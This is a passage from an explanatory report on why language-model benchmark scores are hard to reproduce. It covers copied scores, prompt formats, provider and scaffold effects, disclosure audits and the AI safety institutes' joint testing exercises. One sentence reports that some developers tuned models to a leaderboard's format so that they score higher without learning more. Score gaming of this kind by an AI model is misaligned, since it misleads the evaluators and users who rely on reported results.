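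HELM's own scores aren't reference values either. Mai and Liang mention another outside team that scored Google's Gemini at 65.2 percent, while Google reported 71.8. HELM scored what appears to be the same model at 70.0, which is closer to Google's figure than to the other team's.

Some developers' scores differ simply because the models were prompted differently. Google advertised a score of 90.0 percent for Gemini Ultra, obtained by having the model write out its reasoning before answering, and compared it with GPT-4's score from an ordinary five-shot prompt. With that kind of prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent, below the 86.4 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

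### Do developers rerun the models they compare?

Shared software makes it fairly easy to follow the advice against copying scores, but many developers still copy them. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Developers reran the comparison models under one setup for only eight of the reports, and they took some or all comparison scores from other reports for 22. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation.

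Language models coded the reports for this review, and no person has checked their work. A program confirmed that the quotations they relied on appear in the reports, and the two main coders agreed fairly well on these items. A more serious limit is that 14 of the reports date from before 2024, so the totals can't show whether practice improved after Biderman and colleagues published their advice.

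Copying would do less harm if published scores came with enough detail to judge them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that collects about 102,000 results from many sources and shows what information is missing from each. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed, by the tool's criteria, to rerun the evaluation.

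The basic requirements behind that figure are the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Likelihood scoring uses neither, so the missing fields may not matter for some results. But a result can meet these requirements without including its prompt, which usually matters more.

The tool also flags scores for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than 5 percent. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a score, so no comparison is possible. Of the 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation reported the same metric, 94 exceeded the threshold. But among all model-benchmark pairs with scores from several parties, only 7.2 percent exceeded it, so the apparent rate of disagreement depends heavily on which results one counts as comparable.

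Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance variation. Five points is about 700 questions on MMLU but only eight on HumanEval, where chance alone could produce the difference if a model samples its replies. The threshold can also miss a consistent pattern. If it means five points, it would flag none of HELM's 25 differences, even though the scores of all eight closed models moved in the same direction.

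### Checking new code against published scores

Researchers sometimes can't use a shared harness unmodified, for example because their model works in an unusual way, but they can still check their own code by running it on models with published scores. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) did this in *dQwen3.5* for a family of diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in flexible order instead of always writing from left to right. They ran four earlier diffusion models through their code and compared the results with 18 scores published by those models' developers. The median difference was about two points.

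Two of Xue and colleagues' scores were about 13 points lower than those reported by the models' developers. Dream-7B scored 44.5 on HumanEval, compared with the developers' 57.9. Its developers had sampled the replies with some randomness and used a separate program to clean up the code, while Xue and colleagues always took the most confident prediction. Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4 on MBPP, another programming benchmark, compared with the developers' 75.9. Its developers had used a set of 378 problems, while Xue and colleagues used the 500-problem version. These differences could plausibly explain the lower scores, and rerunning the models with their developers' settings would test this.

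The check also helps a reader judge the paper's main comparisons. Xue and colleagues report that their 2-billion-parameter model beats CoDA, a diffusion model of similar size, on six of seven benchmarks. One of the six is MBPP, where their model scores 34.2 and CoDA scores 33.8, a difference of two problems out of 500. CoDA's developers had published a score of 35.2, and if Xue and colleagues had copied it, their model would have trailed CoDA. A cautious reader would therefore treat the two models as tied on MBPP.

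### Consistent scores can still be misleading

None of this shows that a benchmark measures what people want to know. Biderman and colleagues say they designed the harness to keep measurements consistent "regardless of (construct) validity", that is, whether or not a score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. They did so because they are building infrastructure and think researchers should be able to run any benchmark on any model, including benchmarks that EleutherAI's own staff dislike.

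This division of labour is sensible, but the harness still isn't neutral, because many users will keep the default prompts. The developers base each default on the procedure that companies training models agree on, if there is one, and otherwise on the benchmark's official code. They argue that these companies are hard to influence and often don't let outsiders rerun their models, so others have to copy their methods to get comparable scores. They may well be right, but this policy also gives the companies considerable influence over how others test their models.

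Developers can also tune models to a popular default format. Biderman and colleagues report that some fine-tuned models to match the format of Hugging Face's leaderboard, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness. Such a model would score higher for every laboratory using that version, without learning anything about the subjects tested.

The opposite error is harder to notice. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B scores 72.4 percent on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, when the options are hidden, but only 26.5 percent, about the level of guessing, when the prompt lists lettered options. Biderman and colleagues write that if the lettered format had been standard when they built the model, they could well have concluded that their training data was worthless.

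## Testing one model at several organisations

Two organisations can run the same version of a benchmark with the same prompt and still get different scores, because a model's answers also depend on the hardware and software that run it. When both organisations access the model through a provider, neither can see most of the details of that hardware and software.

### Identical requests, different answers

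Identical requests to a model on a provider's servers often get different answers, even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. The server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can make the token probabilities very slightly different. If two tokens were nearly tied, this may change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards can change.

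In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked hosted models to rank ten candidates, then sent the same requests again the next day. Agreement between the rankings was 0.78, below the minimum of 0.99 they had set in advance. In a follow-up, repeats on the same day agreed about as well as repeats a day apart (0.805 and 0.800), so overnight updates were probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Median agreement at four providers was between 0.74 and 0.88. Software designed to make results independent of batch size helped on a private server, but only while the server was quiet.

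A benchmark score would usually vary much less than this. The candidates were often almost tied, and swapping two of them changes a ranking, whereas a model that strongly favours one option in a multiple-choice question will keep choosing it. Still, testers using a hosted model can't assume the repeatability variance is close to zero.

How much a score changes between reruns depends on how the model's mistakes are spread over the questions. For example, two hypothetical models might both average about 75 percent on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. The first has about a 75 percent chance of answering each question correctly, while the second always gets the same questions right, about three quarters of them. The usual standard-error formula gives about 3 percentage points for both, but only the first model's score will change between runs, typically by about 3 points.

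NIST AI 800-3, a report from February 2026, separates the variation in a model's results on the same question from the variation between questions. NIST's summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83 percent. The models answered each question about tables of data more consistently than each question about logical arguments, but their performance varied more between table questions. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. The usual formula overstates the uncertainty of accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Two laboratories that use the same questions should therefore compare the gap between their scores with the variation within questions, which they can only measure by repeating the test.

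### What the provider adds

Providers can also change scores by much more than rounding does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compared providers of five open models on GPQA-Diamond. It changed only the provider and averaged four runs for each. Every model's score depended on the provider, and several faults contributed:

- Some providers returned empty replies, or cut replies off before they reached the token limit.
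- Some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, and Epoch dropped providers that didn't allow that many.
- One provider didn't receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so gpt-oss-120b scored the same at all three levels.

Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If this happened to 5 percent of requests, a model that would otherwise score 80 percent would get 76. Epoch chose this rule to compare providers. For its public results, it normally reruns a test until no errors remain. Two laboratories that use the same provider but handle errors differently could therefore publish different scores.

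Prompts mattered less in Epoch's tests. Widely used evaluation programs differ in their GPQA-Diamond prompts and in their default temperatures, which range from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied both for gpt-oss, the average score ranged only from 74 to 80 percent. The differences were not statistically significant, and reruns of a single implementation varied about as much. Epoch also found that developers' GPQA-Diamond scores matched independent runs, unlike their MMLU scores for closed models, which differed from HELM's.

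This is far from the 58-point range that Parupudi reported for one model. The most likely reason is that gpt-oss reasons at length before answering and all the prompts list the options, so neither hidden options nor an eight-token limit on replies affects its scores. With only 198 questions, though, Epoch's test could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points.

The programming interface used to access a model can affect its score more than the prompt does, even with one provider. Epoch cites the developer MiniMax, which reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between its own interface and the common OpenAI-style one.

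### How the scaffold enters the score

An agent works through a task in steps, and its scaffold controls most of what happens between them. On a programming task, the scaffold gives the model a problem description and a list of tools. When the model replies with a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output. The scaffold also shortens the history when the text grows too long, handles errors and determines when to stop. A model that fails under one scaffold may succeed under another because the second keeps more of the model's earlier work available or provides a better search tool.

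*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent under a standard scaffold ("harness" is the paper's term) and 55.4 percent under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models under the standard scaffold, which scored between 41.0 and 45.9 percent.

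Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that scaffolds often matter more than models when the models are of similar ability. The finding depends largely on that condition, because six models chosen for being close together will have a small gap between them, and adding a weaker model would widen it. The warning is still useful in practice, because close models are the ones people most want to rank. Epoch found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking when only the scaffold changed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems.

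Papers often omit the details readers need to account for this. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after failing to explain a ten-point gap between two reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. They scored twelve papers that had each introduced a benchmark, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of up to five kinds of information, then averaged the scores.

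| Information | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older, static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Reasons for failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment. Some named a downloadable image of the environment by its label, but the maintainers can later attach the same label to a new image. A second laboratory that follows the instructions a year later may then unknowingly test the agent in a different environment.

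One auditor scored everything in a single pass, and the marks for cost look inconsistent. The MBPP paper got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper reported training time and got zero. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also suggest that the scaffold row pulls the agent average down, but excluding it lowers the average slightly, to 0.36. The missing costs and environment details are firmer findings than the gap between the averages. These findings describe the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers reporting scores on them may disclose more.

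### One setup for all, or the best for each?

If every developer tests its model with its own scaffold, readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from the model or from the software around it. Zhang and colleagues therefore want testers either to use one disclosed scaffold for all models or to run every model with every scaffold in a set. The second design requires more runs, but it shows whether the ranking depends on the scaffold. In one of their examples, adding a search tool to an otherwise identical setup reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

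That example is also a reason not to rely on a common scaffold, which, like HELM's common prompt, may suit some models better than others. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack has another reason, because an attacker would use whatever setup works best and a plain scaffold could give a dangerously low score. Epoch accepts a standard scaffold for comparing models but thinks leading products such as Claude Code are needed to test the limits of their abilities. It also warns that adapting the setup to each model risks tuning the setup to the benchmark.

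*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance issued in July 2026 by government institutes from nine countries and the EU through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, takes a middle position on standardisation. It says evaluators should always grade different models' answers with the same criteria and graders, but how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on their aim. They should hold a prompt constant when testing whether it works better for one model than another, but may adapt it when testing what a model is capable of.

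Common grading is sensible, but Abbas and colleagues' work on refusals shows that it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. To prevent tuning to the test, the institutes advise adjusting the setup on one part of the questions, as a rule of thumb 70 to 80 percent, and reporting a score only on the rest. On GPQA-Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions for the score. For a model that scores 75 percent, the standard error would roughly double, to about 6 or 7 points.

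The institutes also recommend running each question several times and recording the provider, model version and settings. Before the full test, evaluators should check that early results are broadly consistent with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This check would catch many of the faults that Epoch found. It could also make laboratories' results agree more closely than they should, if laboratories look for errors only when their score differs from the published one.

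This guidance does not cover agents, although scaffolds matter most for them. For agents, the institutes refer evaluators to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2. NIST released that document as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, and no final version seems to have appeared since. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

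### The institutes' joint tests

The same network, founded as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has held three joint exercises. In a full interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories run the same tests, with enough repeat runs for ISO's calculation. The table shows how close each part of the exercises came to this.

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the same tests | Repeat runs |
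|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, pilot | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK and Singapore, on two of three benchmarks | none reported |
| February 2025, safety in ten languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Singapore and Japan in Japanese, Singapore and Australia in Mandarin | a few, before the main test |
| February 2025, cybersecurity | Mistral Large | UK only | ten attempts per task |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | two unnamed models | Singapore only, apart from variations | none in the main test |
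| July 2025, cybersecurity | two unnamed open models | UK, EU and Australia | ten attempts per task |

The institutes' main findings don't include a between-laboratory variance for any of these tests, but the pilot's scores are complete enough to estimate the spread. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that all three laboratories tested Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The US and Singapore used the same examples. Llama scored 96.4 percent in the US test, 94.8 in the UK's and 89.9 in Singapore's. After reading each other's code and transcripts, the laboratories traced the gap to token limits and how their programs extracted answers, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

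With one result per laboratory, ISO's reproducibility variance is the variance of the three results. The standard deviation was 3.4 points before the correction and 0.9 after it. Three laboratories give only a rough estimate, but the first figure is the better guide to what independent testers would have published, because the second comes from laboratories that had already exchanged information. The US and UK reported margins of 0.5 and 0.6 points. These match the standard-error formula for GSM8K's 1,319 questions, so they probably reflect the number of questions rather than variation between reruns.

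On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the laboratories deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK gave basic instructions without examples and scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and scored 77.5. The US gave no examples, but it wrote detailed instructions, refined them for this test and had the model reason before answering. It scored 82.7. Because the US changed several things at once, it is unclear which of them helped. Only the US ran the third benchmark, which tests knowledge in fourteen languages.

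The institutes concluded that they should agree on methods in advance, and they did so for the cybersecurity tests of February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time and made the answers easier to compare across languages. But the UK ran all of those tests, so they don't show how much results would have differed between laboratories.

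In the language tests, Singapore gave each model up to 699 prompts per language to check, for example, whether it would help with crimes or reveal private information. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that Japan and Australia repeated the tests in one language each, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This was a good design for measuring how much the environment matters, but the chapter on Japanese gives Japan's results without comparing them with Singapore's.

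Grading caused more disagreement. A language model judged every reply, and people then checked its verdicts. Japanese annotators found 81 of one model's 400 replies to one set of prompts unacceptable, and the judge had accepted 40 of those. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced them. For the next exercise, the institutes kept the verdicts on a separate sheet and added a second judge.

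That exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. In the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore ran 156 tasks per language in nine languages. The two models behaved safely in about 46 and 23 percent of cases on average, and the judges disagreed with the human annotators in roughly a quarter of cases. France tried another model and a different prompt for the judge, and Korea varied the temperature and model size. These runs show the effect of changing the method, but not whether France or Korea would have reproduced Singapore's scores.

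The cybersecurity part came closer to a round robin. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared baseline for two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). The laboratories set the temperature to 0.7 and allowed each agent ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each laboratory then varied different settings.

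In repeat runs, one agent, Model F, solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to its ability on most tasks. Uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. This is consistent with the large scaffold effects on programming benchmarks, because these changes were small and the agents worked around a missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line.

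The statistical analysis and the detailed results show that Model E got worse as temperature rose, while Model F hardly changed. The closing summary reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, but the labels in the summary were probably swapped. Model F also had extra settings that restricted its choice of tokens, so the same temperature didn't make the two models equally random. This may be why temperature affected Model F less.

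Some tasks were faulty. One Intercode prompt named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found signs of technical problems in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. Such faults would affect every laboratory's score, as would a bug in a shared harness.

Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the runs, with terms for the agent's model, token limit, tools, prompt and temperature, but they list no term for the laboratory. Because each laboratory varied different settings, a difference between laboratories could be mistaken for the effect of a setting. If all three laboratories ran the full baseline, comparing those runs would separate laboratory effects from setting effects, and the ten attempts per task would provide the repeatability variance needed for ISO's formula.
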